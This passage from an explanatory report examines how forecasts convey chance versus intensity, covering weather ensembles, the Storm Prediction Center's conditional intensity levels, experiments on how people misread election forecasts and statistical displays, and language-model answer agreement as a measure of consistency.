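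| Forecast for Day 2 | Score if dry | Score if 30 mm | Score if 60 mm | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten members | 1.5 | 19.5 | 43.5 | 7.5 |
| The mean, 9 mm | 9 | 21 | 51 | 14.4 |
| The median, 0 mm | 0 | 30 | 60 | 9 |

The mean does worst, and an AI weather model trained to minimize squared error learns to forecast the mean. On days like Day 2, it would forecast 9 mm. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts trains its AIFS-CRPS model on a version of CRPS instead. The model makes several forecasts, called members, from the same starting state, with different random noise in each. The first term of the score rewards members for being close to the actual weather, and the second rewards them for differing from one another. Without the second term, every member would move towards the median, and the model would never forecast rain on a day like Day 2.

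WeatherNext Gen is trained differently, as a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a plausible forecast. Its developers then used CRPS to compare it with the European centre's conventional ensemble, and it scored better on most measures. Participants in the 2025 Spring Forecasting Experiment, an annual trial of new forecasting methods in Oklahoma, were due to compare its mean and spread with those of conventional ensembles.

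### Checking the spread with a rank histogram

A rank histogram tests whether an ensemble has the right spread. A forecaster sorts the ten members from lowest to highest and notes which of eleven positions the observed value falls in, from below every member to above every member. If the observation is like another draw from the same distribution, each position should come up about one time in eleven over many days, and the histogram should be flat.

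A U-shaped rank histogram means the observation falls outside the ensemble too often because the members are too close together. A hump in the middle means they are too far apart, and a slope means the forecasts are consistently too high or too low. The air-pressure ensemble that Gneiting and Raftery tested had too little spread, so it would probably produce a U. Developers sometimes widen the spread. The Warn-on-Forecast System, an experimental ensemble for thunderstorms over the next few hours, varies the physics between members because its other methods may understate the model's errors.

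Like good calibration, a flat histogram doesn't make a forecast useful. Using ten random days from past Aprils to forecast April rainfall would produce a roughly flat histogram. A histogram can also be flat because errors in opposite directions on different kinds of day cancel out. Nor does it measure the size of a miss. On Day 2, 61 mm and 600 mm of rain would both fall in the top position, although the CRPS would be 44.5 for the first and 583.5 for the second.

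### Repeated answers from a language model

The forecasts in a weather ensemble differ because forecasters don't know the exact state of the atmosphere or the best way to model it, while ten answers from one language model differ because the software picks each token partly at random. Lowering a setting called temperature makes those picks less random, so the answers agree more, but it adds no information about tomorrow's weather.

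Agreement among a model's repeated answers measures how consistent the model is, not how likely an event is or how large it would be. Suppose a model would give a 60% chance of rain if asked for a percentage. If asked ten times whether it will rain, it might output "yes" every time, because "yes" is the better guess. The agreement would be 100% even though the chance is 60%, and neither number measures how much rain will fall. If asked for the amount on a day like Day 2, the model might output "about 9 mm" all ten times, even though the possible rainfall runs from 0 to 60 mm.

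Consistency can still be informative, as Terranova and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions, but those questions have a fixed right answer. A future event doesn't have one yet, so a model may give the same answer every time even when a wide range of outcomes is possible. The model can also be consistently wrong, because all ten answers come from the same training. Mixing different models, as the High Resolution Ensemble Forecast does, reduces that problem but doesn't remove it if the models share the same errors.

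A better prompt would ask the model for one possible outcome rather than its best guess, since each member of a weather ensemble is one possible outcome. The model might not produce heavy rain at the right frequency, but an evaluator could check the samples with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and a rank histogram, as with weather ensembles.

Meteorologists also check raw member counts against what happened. One system at the Testbed learns from about nine years of past ensemble forecasts and the storm reports that followed. Its developers labelled each location 0 for no severe weather, 1 for severe weather and 2 for significant severe weather, so the system learns about both the chance of a storm and the storm's intensity from the same records. An evaluator could similarly convert agreement among a language model's answers into a chance by checking how often events happened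 at each level of agreement.

### The old severe weather outlook

The US Storm Prediction Center (SPC), part of the National Weather Service, has gone further than most forecasters in reporting chance and intensity separately. Its outlooks map the chance of a tornado, damaging wind or large hail within 25 miles of any point. From 2003, the maps also had hatching wherever the chance of a "significant" event was at least 10% (Ernst, Fellman and colleagues, 2025, *Investigating How NWS Meteorologists, Emergency Managers, and the Public Interpret Conditional Intensity*). Significant events were hail at least 2 inches across, wind of at least 75 mph, and tornadoes rated EF2 or higher on the Enhanced Fujita scale, which rates tornadoes by damage from EF0 to EF5.

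Most tornadoes rate only EF0, but more than 95% of tornado deaths occur in those rated EF2 or above. The hatched area showed whether the unconditional chance of a tornado that strong had passed 10%. It did not show how strong a tornado would be if one formed, and it did not distinguish an EF2 tornado from an EF5.

The 10% rule also kept some of the most important warnings off the map. A strong tornado can't be more likely than a tornado of any strength, so an area with a 5% chance of a tornado could never be hatched. On 19 April 2023, the outlook gave parts of central Oklahoma a 5% chance of a tornado. The forecasters wrote in the accompanying text that "confidence in occurrence/coverage is low, but intensity is conditionally significant", but the map couldn't show this. That evening, storms produced more than a dozen tornadoes in the area, two of which caused EF3 damage.

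The rule caused the opposite problem at slightly higher probabilities. If the chance of any tornado is 10% and the chance of one rated EF2 or stronger is also at least 10%, every tornado must be that strong. *Adding Intensity Information to SPC Outlooks*, a presentation by Bentley, the SPC's warning coordinator, lists this false implication among the reasons for the change.

Vancil, Jirak and Karstens note in *Conditional Intensity Forecast Verification Using Significant Severe Local Storm Reports* that in past outlooks, storms tended to be more intense where the forecast chance was higher. Readers could therefore get some information about intensity from the chance alone, as with basketball margins. That relation fails in cases like the Oklahoma outbreak.

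### The new intensity levels

In March 2026, the Storm Prediction Center (SPC) replaced the hatched area in its outlooks with up to three Conditional Intensity Groups, which it also calls intensity levels. These indicate how likely a tornado is to be strong if one occurs.

| Level | Tornado | Wind | Hail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None drawn | Mostly EF0 to EF1 | Mostly under 74 mph | Mostly under 2 inches |
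| 1 | Reasonable maximum EF2 | Peak gusts of 74 mph or more | Largest over 2 inches |
| 2 | Reasonable maximum EF3 | Bow echo or derecho possible | Largest over 3.5 inches |
| 3 | Reasonable maximum EF4 | High-end derecho | No such level |

Each level stands for a distribution of intensities, although the labels sound like forecasts of size. About 15% of all tornadoes are EF2 or stronger. At level 3, which the Storm Prediction Center (SPC) reserves for potentially historic outbreaks, the share is nearly 40%, and tornadoes of EF4 or above are 37 times as likely as usual. Most tornadoes at level 3 would still be weaker than EF2, so a reader who took "reasonable maximum EF4" as the expected strength would greatly overestimate most of them. The center's *SPC Convective Outlooks* also warns that the distributions are targets over many events, and that a single event is unlikely to match them.

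The chance of a strong tornado combines both parts of the forecast:

P(strong tornado) = P(tornado) × P(strong | tornado)

The chance of a strong tornado is the chance that a tornado forms multiplied by the chance that it is strong if it does. A day with a 30% chance of a tornado and a 10% chance that it is strong has a 3% chance of a strong tornado, and so does a day with a 10% chance of a tornado and a 30% chance that it is strong. The first day is likely to bring more tornadoes, but the second is more dangerous if one forms.

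At level 3, a 15% chance of a tornado multiplied by a roughly 40% chance that it is strong gives about 6%, which would have been too low for the old hatched area. This assumes at most one tornado nearby. If there were three, each with an independent 40% chance of being strong, the chance of at least one strong tornado would be 78% (1 − 0.6³). The second factor therefore has to be the chance of at least one strong tornado, given that any tornado occurs.

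The SPC also publishes unconditional chances. The National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-11* (2026) lists probabilities for tornadoes of at least EF0, EF1, EF2, EF3 and EF4, along with four hail sizes and five wind speeds. The probabilities for each hazard form a coarse distribution of outcomes. A user who cares only about hail above 3.5 inches can look up that chance without multiplying probabilities.

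### One overall category

The outlook's best-known feature still merges chance and intensity. The SPC converts them into a single category from 1 (Marginal) to 5 (High), using a lookup table. These are some of the entries for tornadoes:

| Chance of a tornado | No level drawn | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 30% | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 15% | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
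| 10% | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5% | 2 | 2 | 3 | not used |

Category 3, or Enhanced, can now mean a 60% chance of mostly weak tornadoes or a 5% chance of a tornado that could well be strong. The new table gives intensity more influence than the old one, which put an area with a 60% chance in category 5 even if it wasn't hatched. But there are now nine ways to reach Enhanced instead of three, so someone who sees only the category learns less about which kind of day to expect and has to check the separate maps to find out.

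Separate forecasts also let the SPC estimate the range of possible tornado counts, injuries and deaths, which a category can't provide. Its Impacts System uses the maps of tornado chance and conditional intensity to simulate 10,000 versions of the day. In each one, it places tornadoes, assigns their strength and path from historical data, and overlays them on maps of where people live. For 31 March 2023, forecasters could look up both the median number of tornadoes and a reasonable worst case at the 95th percentile.

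### Whether forecasters can separate the two

Forecasters first tried the method at the 2019 Spring Forecasting Experiment. *Exploring Conditional Intensity Forecasts* (2019), a blog post from the National Severe Storms Laboratory, describes a case from North Dakota on 16 May. Several ensembles differed widely on how severe the storms might become. The team forecast a chance of severe hail but drew no area for significant hail because they doubted that conditions could support it. There were no reports of 2-inch hail, and radar estimates showed none.

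Ernst and colleagues report that 70% of the participants who made intensity forecasts that year rated the task from "neither difficult nor easy" to "very easy". Participants gave the lead forecasters' chance maps and intensity maps the same median rating, 7 out of 10.

SPC forecasters then made intensity forecasts internally from November 2021. Vancil and colleagues, two of whom work at the SPC, checked the first seven months against storm reports. The intensity areas contained nearly 70% of the significant tornadoes but only about 40% of the weaker ones. For wind, the figures were about 45% and 25%. For hail, the areas caught 40% to 55% of the significant reports, depending on the time of day the forecast came out, and 20% to 30% of the others. (Ernst and colleagues cite this study as finding 90% of significant hail and wind inside the intensity areas, but that figure applies to the whole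 area with any forecast chance.)

The forecasters could therefore tell, to some extent, where storms would be more intense if they formed. The evidence for the highest level is limited because the forecasters used it for tornadoes on three days at most. Two unusually well-forecast derechos may explain why wind forecasts did best. The study didn't test whether the old hatched areas would have done as well over the same months.

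Bentley says observed intensities in most of the bigger events of 2025 came reasonably close to the targets. The 2025 forecasts were internal, so they don't show how the public outlooks performed in 2026.

### How users reacted to the prototypes

In 2022, Ernst and colleagues tested early designs in a survey of 1,409 US residents and 444 emergency managers, the local officials who plan for disasters. Each person saw one of three maps, which showed the same tornado chances but had no hatching, single hatching or double hatching to mark intensity. Both groups rated the risk at a marked location in Louisiana from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Residents also rated how likely they would be to change their plans, and emergency managers rated how likely they would be to recommend that others change theirs.

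| Average rating | No hatching | Single | Double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, risk | 2.96 | 3.07 | 3.36 |
| Public, change plans | 3.58 | 3.55 | 3.73 |
| Emergency managers, risk | 2.86 | 3.04 | 3.66 |
| Emergency managers, recommend change | 3.50 | 3.73 | 4.16 |

Both groups saw more risk when the map showed higher intensity, and emergency managers reacted more strongly to double hatching. This is sensible, since a stronger tornado is more dangerous. But "risk" can mean chance, severity or both. Some respondents may have understood that any tornado would be stronger, while others may have thought a tornado was more likely. The results can't distinguish these interpretations because the survey had no separate questions about chance and intensity.

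The wording of the maps made a mix-up more likely. Their legends called EF2 tornadoes "likely" or "very likely" in the hatched areas, but this meant likely if a tornado occurred. In focus groups that October, one forecaster worried that the public would think EF2 tornadoes were likely that day. Eight of the 18 forecasters said the graphic had to make clear that the forecast applied only if a tornado occurred. Nine preferred to keep the product for internal use, while six would share it with the public. Six of the seven emergency managers would share it with both partners and the public.

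The forecasters also found the hatching hard to read on top of the tornado chances, and 14 of them preferred a separate map for intensity. Ernst and colleagues tested separate maps in 2023 with 1,513 members of the public. Each person saw a tornado or hail forecast, with intensity either layered over the chances or shown on a second map beside the first. The legends now described the chances as "low", "medium" and "high chance".

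Separate maps raised the perceived tornado risk from 3.06 to 3.26. The smaller rise for hail, from 3.36 to 3.45, was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in willingness to change plans. The forecasters had expected separate maps to be easier to understand, but people were about equally confident that they understood either format, with averages between 3.81 and 3.91 out of 5. The survey didn't test whether they actually understood the maps, and someone who mistakes intensity for chance may feel just as confident as someone who doesn't.

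A stronger reaction can also put people in more danger. Ernst and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who saw a higher chance of an EF2 or stronger tornado more often said they would leave home instead of sheltering there.

The SPC's experience shows that forecasters can report chance and intensity separately every day, and that many users welcome the extra information. It doesn't show that people now confuse the two less often. To test that, researchers could randomly assign people to see the old or the new outlook for the same day, then ask them how likely a tornado is near them and how strong it would probably be if one formed. If the new outlook works as intended, raising the intensity level should change their answers about strength but not about likelihood.

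## Experiments on people who read forecasts and research findings

Other experiments, unlike the tornado surveys, have asked about chance and size separately, usually by giving participants one number and asking for the other. Participants read forecasts of elections, basketball games and rain, or summaries of research, none of which came from an AI system. The results are still relevant to AI evaluation because people who read or grade a model's forecasts must interpret the same kinds of numbers and graphs.

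### From a chance to a margin and back

Between August and November 2016, Urminsky and colleagues showed 1,244 people FiveThirtyEight's forecasts of the US presidential election. One group saw Hillary Clinton's chance of winning and guessed the website's forecast of her vote share. The other group saw the vote share and guessed the website's forecast of her chance of winning. The researchers asked people to guess the website's numbers rather than make their own predictions, so that their political hopes would affect the answers less.

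| Forecast shown | Asked for | Average guess | Actual forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75.4% chance | Vote share | 60.6% | 52.5% |
| 52.7% vote share | Chance | 59.3% | 74.1% |

People who saw a candidate's chance of winning imagined a bigger lead than the forecast contained, and people who saw the vote share imagined a smaller chance. This pattern, the chance-margin discrepancy, appeared in all five rounds of the study. Chicago Booth's *How Opinion Polls Are Presented Affects How We Understand Them* gives the example of a forecast with an 85% chance of winning and a 53% vote share. People who saw the 85% chance guessed a 62% share on average, and people who saw the 53% share guessed a 62% chance.

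The format also affected how people felt about the forecast. Four days before the election, 226 people rated it on a seven-point scale from very good to very bad news. Ratings from those who saw a 64% chance averaged 1.75 points from neutral, compared with 1.38 for those who saw a lead of 51.5% to 48.5%. The format made no significant difference to whether they intended to vote.

Urminsky and colleagues asked 221 people to make the same conversions for the four basketball games. People who saw the chances overestimated the expected lead in every game. People who saw the leads underestimated the favourite's chance in three of the four. The exception was the closest game, where the favourite's 54% chance left little room to underestimate.

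In a betting study, 418 people each had $5 to bet on either of two basketball teams or keep, knowing that the researchers would pay out for five of the participants. A winning bet paid $3 for each dollar. When the favourite had a 91% chance of winning and an expected lead of 14 points, people who saw the chance bet $2.39 more on the favourite than on the underdog, while people who saw the lead bet $1.62 more. When the favourite had a 56% chance, the format made no significant difference. According to Chicago Booth, people bet more after seeing chances, regardless of how familiar they were with basketball.

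With a 91% chance of winning, each dollar bet on the favourite returned $2.73 on average, so anyone who wanted the highest expected payout should have bet all $5. People who saw the lead bet less, which left them further from that amount. The format that produces the stronger reaction therefore isn't always the one that misleads.

### A jar of marbles

Nobody told the participants in these studies how widely outcomes vary, which could explain why they converted badly. FiveThirtyEight's own conversion could also have been wrong. Urminsky and colleagues therefore ran a fifth study using a problem with a computable answer.

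A jar holds 99 marbles, some red and some green, and every number of reds from 0 to 99 is equally likely. Someone draws 20 marbles, putting each one back before drawing the next, and counts the reds. A statistician uses that count to work out how many more red than green marbles to expect in the jar, and the chance that most of the marbles are red. The 197 participants saw one of these two answers for each of four samples and guessed the other. They could earn up to $1 for accuracy.

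The statistician's calculation uses Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of each possible jar after seeing the sample. Suppose the sample contains i red marbles. A jar with n red ones would produce that sample with a probability proportional to

weight of n = nⁱ × (99 − n)²⁰⁻ⁱ

Because every n was equally likely at the start, these weights also give the relative probability of each n after the draw. The two answers are then

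expected number of reds = sum of (n × weight of n) ÷ sum of all weights

chance that most are red = sum of weights from n = 50 to n = 99 ÷ sum of all weights

The first formula equals 4.5 × (i + 1). If the sample contains 11 red marbles, the statistician expects 54 red and 45 green marbles, a margin of 9.

| Reds in 20 draws | Expected reds in jar | Expected margin | Chance that most are red |
|---|---|---|---|
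| 11 | 54 | 9 | 66.8% |
| 12 | 58.5 | 18 | 80.8% |
| 13 | 63 | 27 | 90.6% |
| 14 | 67.5 | 36 | 96.1% |

Each extra red marble in the sample adds nine to the expected margin, but the chance rises by 14 percentage points, then about 10, then less than 6, so the relation isn't linear here either.

In all four cases, participants who saw the chance overestimated the margin, and those who saw the margin underestimated the chance. Unlike the election guesses, these are certainly errors, because the exact answer could be calculated from the description of the jar. Few people could do that calculation in their heads, however, so the study measures intuition rather than what people could work out with a spreadsheet.

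### A win that seems less likely but larger

Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, asked each participant for both numbers. Their 4,151 American participants read about an invented Senate race in which candidate A shared most of their views. They saw A's forecast vote share (from 45% to 55%), A's chance of winning (from 13% to 87%), or both. These were the average answers to the most favourable forecast:

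| Forecast shown | Guessed vote share | Guessed likelihood of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 55% vote share | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the chance of winning expected a landslide. Across all the forecasts, they were also about 7 points more certain, on a 100-point scale, about who would win.

Nate Silver, the founder of FiveThirtyEight, objected that the experiment's results contradicted the paper's thesis. People who had read that candidate A had an 87% chance of winning put the likelihood at 70%, so they were underconfident, not overconfident. Messing replied that the paper claimed only that people were more confident after seeing a chance than after seeing a vote share. He added that many participants had answered the likelihood question with a vote share, since 38% gave the same number for the likelihood and the vote share.

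Silver's objection is about the chance of a win, while the landslide is about its size. People who saw the 87% forecast underestimated the chance of a win by 17 points and overestimated the vote share by almost 10. Calling them "overconfident" or "underconfident" would describe only one of these errors.

The two forecasts were also not fully equivalent. Half of the people who saw a vote share also saw a margin of error of plus or minus 2 points. By the paper's formulas, that margin applies to the average of 20 simulated polls, while the 87% chance of winning is based on the wider spread of single polls, which has a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. Anyone who read the 2 points as the likely range for the election result would have thought a candidate with a forecast vote share of 55% was almost certain to win. Seeing the margin of error had no effect on people's answers, though, so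 the mismatch probably had little effect on the results.

Westwood and colleagues then tested whether forecasts change behaviour, using a five-round voting game with 1,171 players. Voting cost $1, and players gained $2 if their team won or lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a randomly chosen vote share and chance of winning. Moving the chance of winning 20 percentage points further from 50% lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points. The vote share had no detectable effect, but it varied only between 40% and 60%. Its estimated effect per percentage point was close to that of the chance of winning but much less certain, so the game is weak evidence that people respond only to chances.

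People who saw a candidate's chance of success also expected a larger vote share in a real election. Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*, surveyed 2,934 French people just before the first round of the 2022 presidential election. Some saw forecasts by *The Economist*, either as vote shares or as each candidate's chance of reaching the second round. Compared with people who saw no forecast, those who saw only the chances expected Emmanuel Macron's vote share to be about 4 percentage points higher, and those who saw only the vote shares expected it to be almost 5 points lower.

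People who saw no forecast expected Macron to get about 40% of the vote, and he received about 28%. Forecasts of vote share therefore made people's expectations more accurate than seeing no forecast did, while forecasts given as chances made them less accurate.

### Why the guesses go wrong

Urminsky and colleagues do not settle on a cause. People may assume the wrong distribution of outcomes, or they may use a different rule of thumb for each format. Three more specific explanations fit parts of the evidence.

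The simplest explanation is that people treat a chance and a vote share as the same number. The 38% who gave identical answers support this, although nearly half of them answered 50% to both questions, which could mean that they didn't know. Fewer people copied the number outright. Among people who saw only a chance of winning, 8.6% gave a vote share within a point of it. If the same proportion copied the 87%, they would account for less than 3 of the 8 points by which that group's guessed share exceeded the other group's.

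People who saw both numbers were also less accurate about the likelihood than people who saw only the chance. Seeing the vote share seems to have shifted their answers towards it. But using the same scale for both numbers can't explain the basketball results, because the chance is a percentage and the lead is in points.

A second explanation is that people misjudge the spread. For a two-candidate race, the formula that links chance and size can be rearranged to show the standard deviation that a pair of numbers implies:

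implied standard deviation = (vote share − 50) ÷ Φ⁻¹(chance)

In the 2016 study, FiveThirtyEight's average forecasts imply a standard deviation of about 4 points in election results. Combining the forecast each group saw with that group's average guess implies about 15 points for people who saw the chance and 12 for people who saw the share. People would make both errors if they imagined that results vary three or four times as much as the forecast implied. A 75% chance would then look like a big lead, and a small lead would seem to give a chance of winning only slightly above 50%.

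Average guesses about elections can't distinguish this explanation from the first. Someone who answers 60% to both questions because they treat the two numbers as interchangeable gives the same answers as someone who believes that the standard deviation is 40 points. The French survey provides some independent evidence that people misjudge the spread, because it asked for the lowest and highest vote share each candidate could get. People who saw the chances gave wider ranges for Macron, Marine Le Pen and Valérie Pécresse.

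Answers may also drift towards the middle of the scale when people are unsure. This could explain why people who had just read "87%" answered 70%, even though they had nothing to convert. They may also have distrusted forecasters after 2016, as Westwood and colleagues suggest. A drift to the middle also fits the marble study, because all four correct margins are below the middle of a scale from 0 to 99 and all four correct chances are above 50%. But it can't explain why people who saw a 75% chance guessed a vote share of 61%, which is further from the middle than the correct 52.5%.

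Misjudging the spread is the single mistake that explains the most results, but it doesn't explain why people misreport a chance they have just read. More than one of these causes is probably involved.

### What a 30% chance of rain means

People sometimes mistake the chance of rain for how long it will rain or how much of an area will get rain. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% chance of rain tomorrow*, asked pedestrians in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what that phrase means. The standard meaning is that at least a trace of rain will fall on three out of ten days with similar weather. New York was the only city where a majority gave this interpretation. People in the European cities preferred the interpretation that it would rain "30% of the time", followed by rain over "30% of the area".

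Gigerenzer and colleagues partly blame the forecast, because it gives "30%" without specifying 30% of what. They recommend that forecasters name the group of events, such as days like tomorrow.

The questionnaire may also make people look more confused than they are. Juanchich and Sirota (2019), in *Not as gloomy as we thought*, found that people tend to judge an answer as more correct when it is easier to read. The correct option is usually worded awkwardly, and more people chose it when the researchers used a smoother version.

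Abraham, Bartlett and colleagues (2015), in *Do location-specific forecasts pose a new challenge for communicating uncertainty?*, asked 274 people in and around Reading, England, a similar question. Only 27% chose the standard meaning, and about a third chose "other". Most of the people who chose "other" restated the forecast correctly, for example as a 70% chance of staying dry, which doesn't show whether they understood what the percentage refers to. Among people who chose one of the three specific meanings, 47% were right, 28% chose time and 25% chose area. People aged 40 or under were right more often than older people (57% versus 38%).

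The same survey tested how people combine chance with intensity. Participants rated how likely they would be to change their plans for an outdoor event if the forecast gave a 40% or 60% chance of light, moderate or heavy rain. Their ratings were about 25 points higher for heavy rain than for light rain. Raising the chance from 40% to 60% added roughly 10 points for moderate or heavy rain, but had no detectable effect for light rain.

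This is a sensible way to combine the two, because a higher chance of something harmless gives little reason to stay at home. People who struggle to define a chance of rain can still use one reasonably well. Respondents reported their plans, not how likely they thought rain was, so the survey doesn't test whether heavier rain also seems more probable.

When the forecast gave no intensity, people reacted much as they did to forecasts of moderate or heavy rain, so they seem to have assumed an intensity themselves. Adding a word such as "heavy" doesn't fully solve the problem, because people disagree about what it means. When asked to convert the same words into millimetres of rain per hour, the public generally gave much higher estimates than seven academic meteorologists did, and about a fifth of participants gave no estimate.

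The layout of a forecast can also change which number gets more attention. Abraham and colleagues asked 273 people to choose the best of five times for an outdoor activity, once from a table of words and once from a chart with vertical bars. When they used the table, 147 people chose a time with a high chance of light rain, compared with 120 when they used the chart. A time with a low chance of heavy rain was chosen by 20 people using the table and 49 using the chart. People seem to have paid more attention to intensity when they read the table and to chance when they read the chart. But a second comparison, between a table with percentages and a chart with horizontal bars, found no significant difference.

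### Precision mistaken for size

Hofman and colleagues used their game of sliding boulders to test whether readers of research mistake a precise estimate for a large or reliable benefit. The winner of a contest received 250 "Ice Dollars". The special boulder's 4-metre advantage raised the chance of winning from 50% to 57%, so renting it was worth 17.5 Ice Dollars to someone who cared only about the expected payout.

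In the first experiment, 2,351 people saw a graph of the two averages with either 95% confidence intervals or 95% prediction intervals. The analysis covers the 1,743 who passed an attention check. Where the caption matched the graph, the average answers were:

| | Confidence intervals | Prediction intervals | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed chance of winning | 86% | 67% | 57% |
| Most they would pay | 80 | 50 | 17.5 |

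A second experiment shows that the error comes from misjudging how much outcomes vary. After answering the same questions, 1,830 people used an on-screen tool to show where they expected 100 slides of each boulder to land. Every group placed the averages about right. People who had seen confidence intervals imagined too little variation, with a standard deviation of about 11 metres when the correct figure was 15.3. Those who had seen prediction intervals imagined slightly too much, about 17.5 metres.

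People who saw confidence intervals therefore understood how large the 4-metre advantage was, but thought that single slides varied less than they do. Many concluded that the special boulder would almost always win. The election guesses suggest that people there made the opposite mistake and exaggerated the spread. Most people guessing about the elections saw no range, while the boulder graph showed a narrow range that looked like the range of outcomes.

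Confidence intervals also made people less sensitive to a difference in size. For some participants, Hofman and colleagues increased the special boulder's average to 116 metres, which raised its chance of winning to 76%. The average guess rose by 10 percentage points among people who saw prediction intervals but by only 3 among people who saw confidence intervals, partly because many of them had already answered close to 100% for the smaller advantage.

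Experts have this problem too. Zhang and colleagues ran three randomized experiments with medical professionals, data scientists and university faculty. Graphs that showed only how precisely researchers had estimated an average led them to overestimate treatment effects significantly.

### Significance mistaken for size

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference. It shrinks as either the effect or the sample grows, so a tiny effect can have a very low p-value in a large sample. *Not a panacea* (Eisenhut, Wiemann and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 121 medical students understood this. Each student read three invented research abstracts and rated the size of the effect from 1 (no effect) to 5 (very large).

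The table gives the true size as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For comparison, the special boulder's 4-metre advantage has a d of about 0.26.

| Topic | People per group | p-value | Cohen's d | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol drug | 7,500 | below 0.001 | 0.12 | 3.25 |
| Sense of smell in Cushing's syndrome | 10 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
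| Fish oil and blood pressure | 40 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 2.12 |

The ratings followed the p-values, and the smallest effect received the highest rating. But when Eisenhut and colleagues asked students whether statistical significance indicated how large an effect was, only 18% to 43% agreed, depending on the abstract and the information in it. Some students seem to have made this inference in their ratings even though they rejected it when asked directly.

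The average ratings combine students who saw different amounts of information. Some saw only the sample size and p-value, and about half of them correctly answered that they couldn't determine the size of the effect. Others also saw the means and standard deviations, or both of these and Cohen's d. Showing students all of these figures lowered the rating of the cholesterol drug by 1.4 points and raised that of the Cushing's result by 0.9. Students who saw the effect size therefore probably ranked those two in the right order.

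The extra information did less to stop students from treating statistical significance as importance. For the cholesterol drug, 88% of those who saw only the sample size and p-value agreed that a significant result proved a clinically relevant benefit, and 61% still agreed when Cohen's d was included. Students further into their degrees made about as many errors about p-values as newer students.

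This study is weaker evidence than the boulder experiments. The three abstracts differed in topic, sample size, p-value and effect size, so the study can't isolate the influence of the p-value. Students may also have rated the raw change, such as a drop of about 4 points in blood pressure, instead of the standardized effect. The cholesterol abstract also contained a mistake. The text described a benefit, but the averages showed slightly higher cholesterol in people who took the drug. No student commented on this.

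### Displays that reduce the errors

An obvious remedy for the chance-margin discrepancy is to show both numbers. In the French survey, this cancelled the distortion from the chances, so people expected about the same vote share for Macron as they did with no forecast. Showing both also helped people name the two candidates who would reach the second round, which neither format did significantly on its own. Barnfield and colleagues found that people also made that prediction faster.

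The American results are less encouraging. In the invented Senate race, 34% of people who saw both numbers still gave the same answer for vote share and likelihood, compared with 40% of those who saw only one. People who saw both also guessed more extreme vote shares than people who saw only the share.

For research findings, changing the graph works better than adding an explanation. Hofman and colleagues gave some people a caption that described both the precision of the averages and the variation between slides. Among those who saw confidence intervals, the caption lowered the average price they would pay only from 80 to 72 Ice Dollars. In the second experiment, the researchers compared four graphs. One kept the confidence intervals but stretched the axis to cover the full range of slides. Another was an animation that showed one random slide of each boulder per frame, so viewers could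 see how often the special boulder won.

| Graph | Most people would pay for the 4-metre advantage |
|---|---|
| Confidence intervals | 88 |
| Confidence intervals, stretched axis | 70 |
| Prediction intervals | 52 |
| Animation of single slides | 49 |

The stretched axis helped somewhat, but prediction intervals and the animation helped more, with no significant difference between those two. Even these groups would have paid almost three times the boulder's expected value of 17.5 Ice Dollars. For the larger advantage, their average answers for both the price and the chance of winning were about right.

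Prediction intervals don't show how well researchers know the average. A contestant with one slide left needs to know how much single slides vary, but a health service choosing a drug for a million patients may care more about the average benefit, in which case a confidence interval is more useful. Zhang and colleagues found that experts judged results more accurately when a graph showed both the precision of the average and the variation between individuals.

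## Experiments on whether a worse outcome is called more likely

The severity effect is people's tendency to treat the same stated likelihood as higher when the outcome is worse. They are inferring chance from size. Someone who reads about an 87% chance of winning and imagines a landslide is making the reverse inference. Psychologists first studied the severity effect in people who read probability words such as "unlikely", and later in the forecasters who issue warnings.

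### Separating severity from frequency

A fair test has to compare outcomes that are equally common, because how common an outcome is also affects how people read probability words. *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* (Weber, 1994) reports that people take "likely" to mean a higher probability for rain in London than in Cairo. They seem to average the word's ordinary meaning with the event's base rate (how often it happens in general).

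Base rates can hide the severity effect. In an experiment by Weber and Hilton, people said what probability they thought a "slight chance" meant, once for gastric disturbances and once for skin cancer. Most gave a higher number for gastric disturbances, because they are much more common. But people who thought they had the same risk of both gave a higher number for skin cancer.

In *Communicating Environmental Risks*, Harris and Corner (2011) controlled for base rates more cleanly by keeping the event the same and changing only its consequences. One scenario described a rise in sea level as "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". Some people read that the rise would make an island disappear, while others read that high cliffs protected the island. The sea was equally likely to rise in both versions, yet people gave a higher probability when the island would disappear. Harris and Corner found the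 same pattern in three studies, two about climate change and one about nanotechnology and nuclear materials.

The vagueness of words doesn't fully explain severity effects. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024) reports that other psychologists have also found them with percentages, ratios and probabilities shown as pictures.

### Weather forecasters and a warning grid

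Liefgreen and colleagues tested whether people who issue warnings also describe severe outcomes as more likely. There was reason to expect the opposite, because speakers tend to hedge bad news, and a forecaster who knows that readers exaggerate severe risks might choose a lower category to compensate.

The 363 participants came from weather services and a meteorological college in Southeast Asia. They used a grid designed by the World Meteorological Organization, with four rows for likelihood (very low to high) and four columns for the severity of the impact (minimal to severe). Each cell has a warning colour, from green to red. Participants read about an impact of heavy rain or flooding and its numerical likelihood, such as 20–40%, then clicked on one cell. If severity did not affect how they judged likelihood, they would choose the same rows, on average, for minor and severe impacts.

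In the pilot study, each person placed 64 or 80 warnings covering every combination of likelihood and severity. The main study compared minor with severe impacts, and in some scenarios participants were asked for one warning three days ahead and a second the day before.

| Country | Pilot participants | Severity effect in pilot | Main study participants | Severity effect in main study | Chose higher rows for severe impacts overall (main study) |
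|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 113 | No | 84 | Yes | 61% |
| Philippines | 37 | Yes | 32 | No | 47% |
| Vietnam | – | – | 74 | Yes | 79% |
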